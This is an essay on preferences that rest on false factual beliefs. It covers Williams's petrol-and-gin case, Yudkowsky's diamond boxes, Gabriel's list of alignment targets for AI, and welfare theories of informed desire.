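# Correcting instrumental preferences that rest on false factual beliefs

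## What does it mean for a preference to rest on a false belief?

People want many things only because they expect them to lead to something else. A patient asks for a drug to get well, and a driver asks for directions along the coast road to save time. If the drug does not treat that illness, or a landslide has blocked the road, the request will not get them what they want. If someone else knows this, such as a doctor, a friend, an official or an AI system, they can grant the request, point out the mistake, or serve the purpose behind the request instead.

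Philosophers have discussed preferences that rest on false beliefs as a puzzle about reasons and as a test for theories of paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. Economists encounter them when they try to infer people's welfare from their choices, and doctors when patients demand or refuse a treatment. Developers of AI systems now encounter them too, since users often ask for things because of a mistaken belief. People generally object less to correcting someone's beliefs about means than to changing their ends, but assessing that contrast requires some definitions.

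### Ends, means and facts

An *intrinsic preference* is a preference for something for its own sake. Most people have an intrinsic preference for being free of pain. An *instrumental preference* is a preference for something only because the person believes it will bring about something else they want. Few people would choose a root canal except to get rid of a toothache. The choice theorists Dietrich and List credit the distinction to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1963 book on the logic of preference, which uses the word "extrinsic" for "instrumental".

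A preference can be both intrinsic and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry also describes "realizer" desires, where the thing wanted is an instance of the end and not a cause of it. Someone who holds back from shouting at a noisy drunk may do so because holding back is itself a way of being civil. Realizer desires can also rest on false beliefs. A traveller who tips a waiter out of courtesy, in a place where tips give offence, has a false belief about what counts as courteous.

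A *factual belief* is a belief about how the world is, for instance that the pharmacy closes at six. An evaluative judgement is about what is good or worth wanting, for instance that an evening with friends matters more than an evening's work. Going to the pharmacy can settle when it closes, but no check of that kind can settle which evening matters more. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Ordinary speech blurs the distinction. For example, "This medicine is good for colds" sounds like an evaluation, but it is mostly a factual claim that people who take the medicine recover sooner.

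An instrumental preference depends on both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its strength in a rational person rises with the strength of the underlying desire and the apparent usefulness of the means. Because only apparent usefulness counts, a false belief can produce as strong a preference as a true one. It is less clear whether the result is a desire. The blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) describes someone tempted to eat a plastic apple they think is real. Intuitively, the person desires to eat it, but if satisfying a desire is supposed to be good for someone, this can hardly be one. Bernard Williams's better-known case of a man about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin raises the parallel question of whether he has a reason to drink it.

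### Probabilities and wants

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, keeps the two ingredients in separate places. The value of an act $A$ is a sum over its possible outcomes $o$:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

$P_A(o)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ follows if the person does $A$, and $U(o)$ measures how much they want $o$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls outcomes the objects of non-instrumental preferences and acts the objects of instrumental ones. Theorists often read the probabilities as the person's own degrees of belief. On that reading, a false factual belief is an error in $P$, and correcting it makes $P$ more accurate without changing $U$.

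Richard Jeffrey worked out what a new belief does to a preference in a 1977 model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. Jeffrey gives a fixed utility to every possible world, meaning every complete way that things could be. The value of an option $X$ is the average over the worlds in which $X$ happens, weighted by their probability. When the person comes to accept a proposition $A$, the worlds in which $A$ is false drop out, and

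$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X)$$

The new value of $X$ is the value the person already placed on $X$ together with $A$. For example, someone may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. She already ranks that toothpaste lower on the supposition that fluoride doesn't prevent them. If she stops believing that it does, this conditional ranking becomes her actual one, and she acquires no new want. By contrast, when someone simply grows tired of a brand of mustard, a basic evaluation changes, which Jeffrey's model cannot represent.

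A preference can rest on a belief about something that satisfying the preference won't change. For example, how much a person wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather they expect there, even though winning doesn't affect the weather.

The model assumes that utilities stay fixed, but someone who learns that they were wrong about a means may also come to care differently about the end. By contrast, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion leave people's underlying preferences unchanged and reflect only changes in information, prices and income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences questions whether belief change can account for every change of preference, because models like Jeffrey's work only under fairly strong constraints.

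### A cold and an antibiotic

A person with a viral cold asks a doctor for antibiotics. They value being well by Friday at 100 and avoiding the drug's side effects at 5. They believe the drug raises their chance of being well by Friday from 0.3 to 0.7. In fact, the chance stays at 0.3.

| | Chance with the drug | Value of taking it | Value of not taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the patient believes | 0.7 | 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
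| As things are | 0.3 | 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

The preference reverses but the aim stays the same, since recovery by Friday is worth 100 in both rows. Taking the drug subtracts 5, so it is worth taking if it raises the chance of recovery by more than five percentage points. A patient who believed the drug gave a 0.7 chance of recovery when the true chance was 0.4 would be badly wrong, but would still want the drug after learning the facts (35 against 30). So a false belief makes a preference mistaken only if the error is big enough to change the ranking.

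The example sets the true effect at exactly zero, but the trial evidence is a little less clear. Cochrane's *Antibiotics for the common cold, an infection of the upper respiratory tract* (2013), a systematic review, pooled six trials with 1,147 participants. The risk of still having symptoms on antibiotics was 0.83 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.14, which includes no effect. Adults on antibiotics had side effects 2.62 times as often as those on placebo. The reviewers concluded that there is no evidence of benefit. But if the 0.83 were real and held for Friday, it would cut this patient's chance of still being ill from 0.70 to about 0.58, and with side effects at only 5 the drug would be worth having. Two things count against that reading: viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses, and the reviewers suspected that many participants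 had undetected chest or sinus infections. A doctor who tells the patient "it won't help" is relying on these reasons as well as the pooled trials.

The patient's belief is common. *Global and regional knowledge of antibiotic use and resistance*, a meta-analysis by Auta, Adewuyi and colleagues published online in November 2025, combined 227 studies from 98 countries. It found that only 42.1% of the public knew that antibiotics do not work against viruses, with national figures ranging from 7.2% in Laos to 77.0% in Sweden. CIDRAP's *Public understanding of antibiotics is insufficient, global study finds* reports that even fewer, 35.1%, knew that antibiotics do not speed up recovery from colds and flu, which is the fact the patient gets wrong. In *Through the Pharmacist's Lens*, pharmacists in Brazil say that customers often ask for antibiotics because they hold the same belief as the patient.

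### Correcting, predicting, acting

The doctor has to correct the belief, predict what the patient would prefer afterwards, and act on that prediction. The table makes these look like a single task, but a doctor can easily succeed at one and fail at the next.

If the patient accepts the doctor's explanation about viruses, the model predicts that they will no longer want the drug. This is a prediction of their *informed preference*, meaning what they would prefer if they had the relevant true beliefs, and it can be wrong. *A mixed methods study to understand patient expectations for antibiotics* combined a survey with focus groups. The respondents had a good general knowledge of what antibiotics do, yet 19.5% would still expect a prescription for a cold or flu and 16.9% would ask for one. These figures cover the whole sample, so some of those who would ask may be the people who lacked that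 knowledge. But the focus groups also mentioned a motive that isn't in the table, which was to keep the illness from getting worse, and the researchers suspected a habit of not wanting to leave the doctor empty-handed. The first motive depends on another factual belief, which may also be false, while the second looks more like a want. For a patient with the second motive, a prediction based only on Friday and side effects would fail because the doctor had misjudged the patient's aims.

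Even if a doctor correctly predicts that the facts would change a patient's mind, that does not settle whether the doctor may act on the prediction without asking. The patient has not changed their mind yet, and the doctor can usually just tell them the facts.

### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give a superintelligent machine, contains an early version of the problem for AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

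Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred will be disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have chosen B if he had known. All of these apply to the boxes, because Fred finds out as soon as he lifts the lid. But in the antibiotic case, three times in ten the patient takes the useless drug, is well by Friday, and feels neither disappointment nor regret. They probably credit the drug. Then there is a mistake only on the last two accounts, which concern what the person wanted and what they would have chosen.

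A helper who knows better has roughly six options in either case. Yudkowsky's own suggestions for Fred cover all but the second line.

| Response | The doctor | Fred's friend |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Writes the prescription | Hands over box A and lets Fred learn from it |
| Comply with a note | Writes it and adds that it will not help | Hands over box A and mentions that the diamond is in B |
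| Inform and ask | Explains about viruses and asks what the patient wants now | Advises Fred to ask for B, or opens both boxes and lets him look |
| Serve the aim openly | Recommends rest instead of the drug, and says why | Hands over box B |
| Serve the aim secretly | Hands over a dummy pill as an antibiotic, to spare the side effects | Quietly moves the diamond into box A |
| Refuse | Prescribes nothing | Destroys box A |

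The list runs from mildest to strongest, though the order of the last two is debatable. A patient who is refused knows where they stand and can go elsewhere, while a patient given a dummy pill cannot object to something they do not know about. *Informing* in the strict sense, the third line, means telling the person that the belief is false and leaving the choice to them. *Overriding* means acting against what the person asks for, whether or not they know it, and covers most of the responses below that line. The friend who moves the diamond is an odd case, because the move makes Fred's false belief true and gives him both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted. A doctor cannot similarly make an antibiotic work against a virus.

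Yudkowsky argues that someone helping a friend should not act on a guess about the friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". The essay does not apply this rule to a wish-granting genie. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it anyway would be hard to distinguish from murder.

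### What an AI might follow

Fred's case separates what a person asks for from what they want. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, drew finer distinctions, with a list of six things that an AI might follow:

1. *Instructions*: what the person tells it to do.
2. *Expressed intentions*: what the person means it to do.
3. *Revealed preferences*: what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
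4. *Informed preferences*: what they would want if they were rational and informed.
5. *Interests*: what is objectively best for them.
6. *Values*: what the AI morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

An AI that follows instructions gives the patient the antibiotic. One that follows intentions could go either way, because the patient intends both to get the drug and to get well. Gabriel also warns that intentions can be misinformed. If the patient has asked for antibiotics with every cold for years, an AI that follows revealed preferences gives the drug too. One that follows informed preferences does not. Neither, probably, does one that follows the patient's interests, because the side effects are bad for the patient whatever the patient thinks of them. An AI that follows values also considers other people, who share the harm when overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

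*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and adds that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive", which makes false belief one defect among several. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) pairs the targets on the list with techniques. It pairs revealed preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior, and informed preferences with methods that try to remove cognitive biases.

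Gabriel has two reservations about informed preferences. First, nobody can observe them directly, so the designer has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people show, and the method is no longer purely empirical. Second, the correction removes only mistakes. A person with all the facts and flawless reasoning may still want to harm themselves or somebody else, so Gabriel thinks an AI that follows informed preferences may need further limits.

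## Does a person have a reason to do what only a mistake makes attractive?

Gabriel's informed preferences are the wants a person would have without their mistakes. They reflect the old idea that a want can be faulty because of the belief it rests on. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume (1739) argued that a "passion", which includes desires as well as emotions, can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may presuppose something that does not exist, as when someone grieves for a friend who is alive. Or the person may act on it by means that will not achieve the end. Hume thought that a desire free of these errors could not be called unreasonable, however strange it was, and wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

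Even in the two faulty cases, Hume blamed the judgement, not the passion. He also expected the passion to end as soon as the person saw the mistake. Of a fruit he wants for its flavour, he writes, "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." He thought the same of anything he wanted only as a means. This is too simple as psychology, since a patient who accepts that antibiotics are useless against a cold may still want a prescription. Hume could reply that such a patient never wanted the drug only as a means to recovery. But then he would be defining what it is to want something as a means, rather than predicting how people behave.

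### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams finds it "very odd" to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He thinks it is natural to say that the man has no reason to do so, although the man thinks he has one.

The verdict is part of a larger theory, in which each person has a *motivational set* that Williams calls S. S contains desires, ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects, none of which need be selfish. An *internal* reason depends on S, so if an act serves nothing in S, the person has no internal reason to do it. An *external* reason would hold whatever S contained.

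On the simplest internal theory, any desire that an act would serve, or that the person thinks it would serve, gives a reason for the act. The petrol case shows what is wrong with the second version, and Williams amends the theory with a proposition that he numbers (ii). Let D be something in a person's motivational set. D gives the person no reason to do an act if either

1. D's existence depends on a false belief, or
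2. the person's belief that the act would help to satisfy D is false.

The drinker fits both halves, depending on which desire D is. If D is the desire to drink what is in this bottle, he has it only because he thinks the bottle contains gin, so the first half applies. If D is the desire for gin, nothing is wrong with the desire, but he wrongly believes that this drink will satisfy it, so the second half applies. On the second description he still wants gin, and if there is some in the cupboard, he has a reason to pour it.

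The first half of Williams's proposition also applies to preferences that are not instrumental. Suppose a woman wants revenge on a neighbour who, she wrongly believes, poisoned her dog. She may want it for its own sake, but her desire depends on a false belief, so by the proposition it gives her no reason to act. The case is less clear when a desire outlasts the false belief that started it. Someone who took up running because they wrongly believed it would cure an allergy may now love running for its own sake. Williams does not say whether a desire depends on a false belief when the belief started it or only when the belief still sustains it, though the proposition is much more plausible on the second reading.

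Believers in external reasons can agree with Williams about the petrol case, since they need not claim there is an external reason to drink petrol. They disagree with him about people like Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he thought it over. If there is a reason for him to enlist, it must be external. Williams thinks that claims of this kind are probably all false, and that the accusation of irrationality they carry is "bluff". Someone who tells the drinker "that's petrol" corrects a factual mistake and appeals to what he already wants. Owen has made no such mistake, so his family would have to get him to want something else.

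### Why the explanation is not enough

There is a decent case that the drinker has a reason. If he drinks, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, in the way reasons explain actions, not the way a slippery floor explains a fall. Williams accepts this, and agrees that the explanation has the same form whether the belief is true or false. He also grants that the man acts rationally relative to his false belief. One could therefore just decide to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol.

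Williams objects that this "looks in the wrong direction", because it treats reasons only as explanations of what people do. Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, separates two demands that Williams makes of a reason. It must be able to explain an action, and it must give the action rational support that the agent could recognise by deliberating. The drinker's desire and belief meet only the first demand. If he deliberated knowing the facts, he would conclude that he had no reason to drink.

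Williams later wrote that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach that conclusion "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, 2016). Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) interprets sound deliberation as imaginative and valid thinking that starts from beliefs without errors. Besides finding means to ends, it includes working out how to fit two wishes into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and settling what would make for an entertaining evening. People may also imagine an outcome so concretely that they stop wanting it. Once the drinker's belief about the bottle is corrected, sound deliberation from his wish for gin might lead him to the cupboard or the pub, but not to drinking the petrol.

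Williams holds that sound deliberation corrects a person's factual errors but not their immorality or imprudence, because anyone who deliberates has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, raises two objections. First, Williams gives no argument that everyone has this interest, though he demands one from people who say the same of morality. Second, even if everyone did have it, that would not show that sound deliberation requires correct information. If every rational person wanted to look at great paintings and not at cheap copies, it would not follow that sound deliberation has to take place in front of a great painting. Sobel agrees that sound deliberation includes the facts and leaves out morality, but thinks the claim needs a different defence, which the paper does not supply.

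A more modest defence may be enough for the drinker. He wants gin, not something he believes to be gin, so his own desire makes the real contents of the bottle relevant, even if he has no general interest in truth. This covers the second half of proposition (ii) well. It works less well for the woman who wants revenge, because her desire, once she has it, could be satisfied by harming an innocent neighbour.

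### Facts the person does not know

A person can also have a reason without knowing it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. On Williams's account, Fred has no reason to take A but has a reason to take B, because B contains the diamond.

Williams holds that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if its relevance to what they are doing is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, we should say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew. The diamond in the next box easily meets this condition. But if there were another diamond under a field in the next county, it would be strange to say that Fred has a reason to go there with a spade. Williams does not work out where the limit falls, but suggests it has to do with whether the person's ignorance helps to explain what they do.

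He states no such limit for false beliefs. A mistake about something remote can remove a reason, just as a mistake about the glass in one's hand can. So it is easier to show that someone lacks a reason they think they have than that they have a reason they have never thought of. A doctor may know that an antibiotic will not help a patient without knowing what the patient has reason to do instead.

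### Having a reason and being rational

Many later philosophers deal with the pull in both directions by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *objective* reasons as facts that count for or against an act, which an informed adviser would take into account. *Subjective* reasons, which some call apparent reasons, are things a person believes that might make it reasonable to act, even if those beliefs are false. Derek Parfit and Mark Schroeder both draw this kind of distinction. The petrol drinker has a subjective reason to drink but no objective one, and the same is true of the patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold.

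Sobel similarly distinguishes being rational from having a reason. He holds that people are rational if they reason well from what they know or could fairly be expected to find out, but that their reasons do not depend on what they could have known. This is why people say in hindsight that they had a reason all along but could not have suspected it.

Some philosophers doubt that people's reasons can depend on facts they have no way of knowing. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and is about to flip a light switch. By an extraordinary coincidence, this will cause a flash of lightning next door and burn the neighbour badly. Thomson thought the person ought not to flip the switch, but many philosophers find that hard to accept when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Some of them, called "perspectivists", hold that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if the person knows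 it or is in a position to know it. Others say that the person ought not to flip the switch relative to all the facts, but may do so relative to what they know.

The dispute affects how to describe a warning. If facts beyond a person's knowledge can be reasons, someone who says "that's petrol" reports a reason against drinking that the man already had. If reasons themselves are limited to his perspective, as some perspectivists hold, the warning may give him a new one. Either way, it answers the question he would ask if he had doubts. The encyclopedia suggests that people use deliberation and advice to find out what they ought to do relative to all the facts. A man who asks "should I drink this?" wants to know what is in the bottle, so telling him that drinking is rational given his beliefs would not help.

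### Does the theory defeat itself?

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, argues that theories like Williams's fail on their own terms. Such theories need a standard for what counts as a sound deliberative route, and that standard either depends on what the person currently wants or does not.

Suppose that whether a route of deliberation is sound depends on the person's attitudes. Endorsing its principles isn't enough to make it sound, because people can endorse principles that nobody could follow. For example, acting only on false beliefs would require true beliefs about which of one's beliefs were false. Getting people what they want isn't enough either, because they sometimes get it through faulty reasoning. This second standard also reduces to the simple theory that Williams set out to improve.

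Suppose instead that the standard does not depend on what the person wants. Deliberating is an action, so if a person has reasons to deliberate one way rather than another regardless of what they want, those are external reasons for action, which the theory was supposed to do without.

The weak step in the argument is from standards to reasons. A proof can be valid even if nobody has a reason to work through it, and perhaps a deliberative route can be sound in the same way. Lillehammer considers the reply that the standards apply to belief and not to action, and answers that someone with no practical reason to meet them plausibly has no reason to meet them at all. A follower of Williams could accept this answer and still call the route sound.

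Lillehammer also concedes that the main argument does not apply to removing false beliefs, because undergoing such a correction is not an action. The correction still needs a standard that does not come from the person's desires, and Lillehammer leaves open whether Williams could accept that. In the petrol case this seems easy to accept, since the standard is just whether the bottle contains gin.

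### Reasons that disappear with knowledge

Sobel attacks the link between reasons and explanation. Williams says that if someone has a reason, it must be possible for them to act for that reason, which would then explain the act. Sobel calls this the "explanation condition" and considers three readings of it. If it means only that the person could do the act, it doesn't help identify which considerations are reasons. If it means that the consideration would move the person in some possible situation, it is still too weak. Brain surgery could give almost anyone a passion for counting blades of grass, so on this reading even people who have never had the surgery would have a reason to count them. If it means that the consideration would move the person after sound deliberation, it restates Williams's theory and so cannot support it.

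Sobel also thinks the theory is false, because some reasons disappear once a person is fully informed. For example, a taste might be worth having exactly once. People who have had it are glad they did and don't want it again, but would recommend it to those who haven't. A newcomer then has a reason to try it, although a fully informed version of the same person would not be moved to. Sobel calls such reasons "fragile". The remedy, also used in informed-desire theories of welfare, is to ask what the informed version would advise the actual person to do, rather than what it would be moved to do itself.

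The petrol case also contains a more ordinary fragile reason. A man who is unsure what is in the bottle has an excellent reason to sniff it, which he would lose if he knew. If people's reasons were whatever would move them once they knew everything, nobody would ever have a reason to check anything. Sobel's adviser avoids this result and still agrees with Williams about the petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* mentions a less demanding condition than full information, that the person has no relevant false beliefs. This would also help, because being unsure is not a false belief, and the unsure man could decide to sniff the bottle by deliberating.

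Finlay thinks nearly everyone has misread Williams. He reads Williams as making a claim about what a reason *is*, with the petrol case central to it, whereas the usual reading has Williams start from the idea that reasons must be able to motivate. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that a reason which justifies an action is a certain kind of explanation of it, in terms of the agent's desires and beliefs. On that account, the petrol drinker has a reason to drink. Finlay takes Williams to keep Davidson's idea but add a condition, so that a reason is what would explain why the person was moved to act if they were free of false belief and ignorance. The fact that a glass contains gin can be a reason to drink from it, but there is no such fact in the petrol case.

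If Finlay is right that Williams was analysing a concept and not offering separate evidence for a thesis, Sobel's complaint that the explanation condition merely restates the theory is much weaker. Finlay replies to the objection about fragile reasons with Williams's "close and immediate" limit. Williams would deny that people have internal reasons which exist only because they cannot deliberate soundly. This may answer the objection for the once-only taste, but not for the unlabelled bottle, where the unknown fact could hardly be closer. Finlay does not set out to defend the argument, and admits that the claim about the concept is presumably its weakest point. On Finlay's own view, a reason may explain why an act would be good in some respect, and not why the person would do it, but this doesn't supply a reason to drink petrol either.

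### The drinker and the bystander

Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that Williams was describing what makes statements about reasons true, not giving people a rule to deliberate by. The man with the bottle thinks "that's gin", not "drinking that would serve an element of my motivational set", and he need not think the second thing to have a reason. An observer can work out his reasons from his motives without sharing those motives. Queloz believes this understanding of reasons can still affect how people deliberate and how they address others whose motives differ.

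A bystander who knows that the glass contains petrol rather than gin knows that the man in Williams's example has no reason to drink it. Whether she may knock it out of his hand or should only warn him is a further question. On Williams's theory, the man's motives do not even settle whether she has a reason to do either, because her reasons depend on her own motivational set. Nor does a person's lack of a reason to do something generally entitle others to stop him. Someone taking a bus to a museum that is closed that day has no reason to make the trip, but others may not force him off the bus.

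## Why is this correction less disputed than others?

If the bystander in Williams's example just says "that's petrol", hardly any philosopher would object. But philosophers would give very different explanations of why she is right, and those explanations lead to different verdicts in cases that look similar.

Much of the difference comes from theories of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. *Desire theorists* think people are better off for getting what they want. *Objective-list theorists* think some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether they want them or not. Desire theorists disagree about whether to count the desires people have or the ones they would have if they knew more.

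### Why the petrol is bad for him

The most influential desire theories count informed desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people fully acquainted with two options were the right judges of which was better for them. Later supporters include Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. In Railton's version, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. An informed version of the drinker would not want him to drink petrol. Sobel's own example is a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and would be miserable. An informed-desire theory implies that the marriage is bad for her, however much she wants it.

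Theorists who count people's actual desires can mostly accept this correction, even though the drinker actually wants what is in the glass, because they leave out instrumental desires. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player only in order to hear the Pixies. Hearing the band makes the listener better off, and turning on the machine adds no further benefit. By the same reasoning, the drinker's desire for the contents of the glass never counted, so the bystander takes nothing from him by telling him what they are.

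Heathwood also has an answer for desires that are not instrumental. Suppose a thirsty man wants, for its own sake, to quench his thirst within the hour, and the only water is in a river that he doesn't know is polluted. In Heathwood's theory, a satisfied desire adds its intensity to a person's welfare and a frustrated one subtracts it. If the man's desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 10, and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 40, drinking comes to 10 − 40 = −30, while staying thirsty comes to −10. Heathwood still thinks that quenching the thirst is good in itself. If the man were to die a few minutes later, before any illness set in, his life would have been better if he drank than if he stayed thirsty. Drinking is bad for him only because the polluted water makes him ill, which it would do even if he knew about the pollution.

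Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise sees no need for a knowledge requirement, and argues that a desire should not count for less merely because a false belief caused it. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* cites Murphy for a more radical possibility, that there are no instrumental desires. The drinker would then have a desire for gin and a belief about a glass, and only the belief would need correcting. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* dismisses views of this kind as implausible. Many people do seem to want to win the lottery, and they would surely stop wanting to if they changed their minds about what winning would bring.

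This correction would be harder to defend if satisfying instrumental desires did count toward well-being. *Desire and motivation* leaves this question open, partly because instrumental and intrinsic desires are hard to tell apart and partly because some intuitions suggest that satisfying an instrumental desire can be good in itself. A patient who leaves the surgery delighted with a useless prescription has perhaps gained something. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, a later paper, counts only desires in which the person is genuinely attracted to the thing, not merely disposed to pursue it. The patient's desire for the prescription might meet that condition. But the gain would have to be weighed against the side effects, and it is hard to believe that it would often be larger.

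Objective-list theorists can say that petrol is bad for the man because it would wreck his health, whatever he wants. If knowledge is on the list, learning what is in the glass may even be a small benefit. They can also give desires some role. Sobel notes in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* that a theory could let people's attitudes help determine their good in some contexts and not in others. For example, taste might settle whether gin or whisky is better for someone, but not whether health is better than sickness. But whether objective-list theorists support correcting a mistake about means depends on the end. They may think a gambler who has the wrong address for the casino would be worse off with the right one, even though his mistake is as plain as the drinker's.

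The theories also disagree about intrinsic desires that arise from false beliefs. One example is a woman who wants revenge on a neighbour because she wrongly thinks he poisoned her dog. Informed-desire theorists discount her desire if she would lose it on learning the truth. Murphy and Heathwood count it for as long as she has it. They can still say that revenge would be bad for her overall, for instance if it landed her in prison, but not just because she is wrong about the neighbour. The petrol case is easier because all these theories count the man's desire for gin, and the petrol doesn't satisfy it.

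### One fact or all of them

The drinker needs to learn only one fact, but some informed-desire theories require much more information. On a *full-information account*, a person's good depends on what she would want if she understood and could imagine everything about the lives open to her. Critics of informed desires have mostly had these more demanding theories in mind.

Connie Rosati is one of the best-known of these critics. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same title, describes two objections. The first is that people may not care what a fully informed version of themselves, an "Ideal Advisor", would want for them. The advisor would need empathy to understand how it hurts friends to have their faults pointed out. Someone without empathy may care no more about the advisor's wishes than someone who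 hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. The second objection is that the advisor may be impossible. To appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, the advisor would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality left with which to prefer one to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it could not exist, and adds that both objections apply only to full information.

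Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994. Nobody can know from experience what each of their possible first kisses would be like, because only one kiss can be their first. But Sobel still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of welfare available.

These objections do not apply to the bystander's correction. The drinker can understand that the glass contains petrol without new emotional capacities and without tasting it. He presumably also cares what he would want if he knew. Rosati later proposed that the conditions for deciding what is good for someone must be ones whose results that person would care about. According to Sobel, Rosati means what people would care about in the best conditions for reflection that they can normally attain. Most people would care whether they would still want a drink if they knew it was petrol, but they might well not care what they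 would want after somehow living every life open to them.

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" seems to pose a more serious challenge. Enoch argues that it makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Desire theorists think that desires make things good for people, so Enoch asks why they want to improve those desires before relying on them. Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. Someone testing which ice creams people like best might have tasters cleanse their palates between flavours so that they can find out what each one is like, without assuming any answer in advance. Enoch also exempts theorists who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that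 many prominent desire theorists do this.

Using information to show people how to get what they already want is different from letting it change what they want for its own sake. This distinction might keep Enoch's objection from applying to means. Donald Hubin takes roughly this approach by counting only actual intrinsic desires, but Enoch thinks Hubin faces an "exactly analogous" challenge to explain why some actual desires count and others do not.

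Enoch's objection applies to theories that correct only means, but this is not much of a problem for the bystander. Whether the glass holds gin does not depend on what the man wants, so checking makes sense for the same reason that repairing a watch does. Even if every actual desire counted, including the man's desire for what is in the glass, telling him that it holds petrol would not frustrate that desire, because he would stop having it. Snatching the glass while he still wanted it would frustrate the desire, so the objection has a little more force against overriding him than against informing him. Enoch also thinks that counting all actual desires gives hopelessly wrong answers about what is good for people, so he is not claiming that drinking the petrol would be good for the man.

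Unlike providing full information, correcting a single belief can make things worse. Suppose a driver plans to take the coast road, unaware that a landslide has blocked it, and believes that the flooded inland road is clear. If someone tells her only about the landslide, she will drive into the flood. A single correction moves a person towards their informed preference only if their other relevant beliefs are reasonably accurate, so a helper would do well to ask what the person plans to do instead.

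### If nothing is objectively valuable

*Moral error theorists*, following J. L. Mackie, think that moral judgements are claims about moral facts and that there are no such facts. On this view, "stealing is wrong" is untrue in much the same way as "she is a witch". It may then seem that "you should not drink this" is untrue as well.

Jonas Olson, who defends moral error theory, thinks the theory leaves room for this correction. A review of his book *Moral Error Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the argument. Moral facts would require some facts to count in favour of actions *irreducibly*, meaning that the favouring could not just be a matter of the fact explaining why an act would satisfy a desire, comply with some norm or fulfil a role. Olson finds irreducible favouring too strange to believe in, given that people's moral thinking can be explained without it. But a reason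 that reduces to facts about desires, norms or roles is not strange. Olson's *The Metaphysics of Reasons* gives chess as an example. Saying that a player has a reason to move a pawn in a certain way normally means that the move is correct given the rules and aims of the game.

"You should not drink this" can be true in the same way, if it means that drinking from the glass would get the man petrol when he wants gin. Olson must give up the claim that the man should not drink it *whatever he wants*. He must also give up the claim that Owen Wingrave must join the army for the honour of the family, whatever Owen wants. So a moral error theorist can truthfully correct people about their means, but not tell them that their ends are wrong.

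The reviewer, Evers, doubts that the line between the two is so sharp. Part of Olson's evidence that moral claims are about irreducible reasons is that people keep arguing about morality with those who seem to share none of their basic values. Evers replies that people may just assume they share enough values to make arguing worthwhile. If so, moral claims might also be relative to somebody's standards, and error theorists could rescue them in the same way as the advice about the petrol.

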